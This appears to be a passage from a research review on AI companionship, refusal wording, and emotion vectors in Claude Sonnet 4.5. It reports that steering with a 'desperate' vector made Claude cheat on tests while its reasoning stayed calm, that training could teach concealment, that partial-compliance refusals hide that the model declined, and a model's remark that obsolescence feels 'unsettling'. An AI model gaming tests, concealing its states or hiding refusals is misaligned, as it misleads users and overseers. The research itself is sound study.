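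Longer studies have not settled whether companionship from a model helps or harms users. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. It links sustained companionship with less contact with other people, and that in turn with lower wellbeing. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use a companion, so something else in the users' lives could explain the link.

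The effects also depend on the person and the product. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which both the type of conversation and the choice of text or voice affected emotional dependence. People who already trusted the chatbot, or found it socially attractive, became more dependent.

Some people would not have more human company if they stopped talking to a chatbot. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) includes an interview with a disabled user who said that talking to a chatbot let her save her limited energy for the people she could see. Without it, she said, she would be "more alone and more sad".

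### Do users accept kinder refusals?

Users dislike blunt refusals, but the wording they like best can hide that the model has refused. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people to rate the replies in eight exchanges each. A flat "I can't answer that" got the lowest ratings, and refusals that gave a reason or offered a safer topic got somewhat better ones. The best-rated refusal was partial compliance, which gives general information but leaves out details that someone could act on. It had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal on ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction.

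A partially compliant response never states that the model is declining, and Zheng and colleagues describe it as deliberately vague. A user could mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one. High ratings are also a poor measure of safety, since people in the study preferred full compliance even when their assigned motive was harmful.

Explaining a refusal is a more open way to soften it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. People who received these explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied overall than people who received no refusals.

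Neither experiment tested empathy by itself. Tang and colleagues came closer. They surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, including both users who sought mental health support from chatbots and professionals who provide such care. Users found hard refusals, such as "I can't talk about that", easy to recognise but shaming. Soft refusals, which change the subject, could feel gentler at first. But one disabled user came to see them as "camouflaged" and preferred hard refusals, because they let her tell that something she had written had triggered the system.

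The people interviewed wanted refusals that acknowledged their feelings without blaming them. One liked a companion app's message that it was still learning to talk about a topic, because it attributed the limit to the system rather than to her. Others wanted the model to ask what they meant before refusing. Standard advice could undermine an otherwise kind refusal. Suggesting a walk outside can hurt someone whose disability prevents it, and some users feared that a crisis line might send the police. Another user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it was right, so a user's first reaction is not always the best measure of a refusal.

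Two other works recommend a similar approach. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) finds that repeating the same refusal leads users to escalate or leave, and suggests acknowledging their point of view and offering a next step. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can harm someone in distress, and proposes a standard of "compassionate completion".

A refusal can be both kind and clear. In an invented example, a user asks for help getting into a former partner's account, and the model replies: "I won't help you get into her account. Being shut out like this clearly hurts, and I can help you work out what to say to her." A proper test would show people the same refusal with and without the sympathetic sentence, then ask how they felt and whether they understood that the model had declined. Li and colleagues, who classified the wording of refusals, also say user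 studies are still needed to measure its effects on trust, shame and perceived support.

### How post-training changed Claude's emotion vectors

Post-training, which turns a text-predicting base model into an assistant, can shift a model's emotional tone without any steering. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by measuring the activity of the same emotion vectors just before each reply. Vectors such as "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy" were more active in the post-trained model. Those for "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic" were less active, as were hostile ones such as "spiteful".

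The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally difficult questions (r = 0.90), though somewhat larger for the difficult ones. Post-training therefore seems to have made the model less emotional in general, rather than teaching it when to be warm.

The result can still be a better reply to a vulnerable person. For example, one user had cut off most people in favour of the AI and asked it not to criticise this. The base model expressed concern, but it also said it was honoured by the user's trust and proposed that they find ways to feel understood by others "while maintaining our special connection".

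The "loving" vector was still highly active in the finished model, whose reply called the isolation a warning sign and said that "getting you" meant "being real with you". The reply also did not present the model as a partner in a special relationship, which Kirk and colleagues' vector was designed to make a model do.

These are single replies, and post-training changed much besides the emotion vectors, so the gloomier tone may not have caused the frankness.

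The finished model was less enthusiastic than the base version but made no fewer claims about feelings. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base version replied that it was flattered, while the finished one replied that such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". When asked about being withdrawn from service, the base version replied that it had no strong sense of self-preservation, while the finished one replied that, if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence".

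### Should training suppress emotional expression?

Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to make such remarks, or penalising any sign of distress, could teach it concealment. This is because emotion representations come largely from pretraining, when the model learns to predict human writing. A later penalty on distressed wording might teach the model to write calmly while leaving those representations in place.

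Some evidence suggests that calm wording can hide an active emotion representation, since steering with "desperate" made Claude cheat while its reasoning stayed composed. But the researchers caused that mismatch by adding a vector, and they have not shown that penalizing emotional wording would cause it too. The fear that concealment would spread to other kinds of dishonesty rests on an analogy with experiments in which models that learned one kind of bad behaviour went on to show others. To test the argument directly, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with a penalty on distressed wording and one without, then compare their emotion vectors and their honesty on unrelated tasks.

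Suppression could also remove something useful. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that a model without negative emotion representations might fail to respond properly to genuinely worrying situations. In transcripts from Claude's training, the "angry" vector was active when the model refused to design features that would exploit children. The vector may not have helped cause the refusal, but its activity is a reason to check before removing it.

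The researchers suggest changing pretraining instead. Developers could include more text that shows resilience under pressure, composed empathy, and warmth with appropriate boundaries, some of it about AI characters. In principle, this would shape the representations themselves, leaving less to suppress. Nobody has shown that it works, and the researchers say they are highly uncertain about the best approach. Adding good examples seems safer than filtering out bad ones, because a model needs to learn about unhealthy emotions to recognise them in users.

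#### The objection that emotional expression misleads users

If emotional language in models is not suppressed, users may take it as evidence of a mind or a friendship. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that attributing human emotions to models can lead to misplaced trust or too much attachment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a relationship-seeking model raised ratings of how conscious AI seems by 11.0 points out of 100, and belief that it really is conscious by 4.9 points. A single conversation had no significant effect on belief that AI really is conscious. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious, but the way a model talked had shifted their opinions, even though it is not evidence either way.

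People can become attached to a model even when they know it is a machine. One user told Tang and colleagues that he felt "kind of betrayed" by a refusal even though he knew it came from safety rules. Another felt he was "losing a friend". A clinician in the same study pointed out that her profession took a long time to establish boundaries between therapist and patient, and that none exist for chatbots.

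The two concerns do not have to conflict completely, because developers and users need different information. Sofroniew and colleagues propose that models report emotional considerations in their reasoning. A coding model could note in its reasoning that repeated failures are pushing it toward a shortcut, and tell the user that the tests can't be passed honestly, without telling anyone that it feels desperate. But training a model to keep emotional language out of its replies is itself a mild form of suppression. It would be less worrying if the model still answered truthfully when a user asked what had influenced its work.
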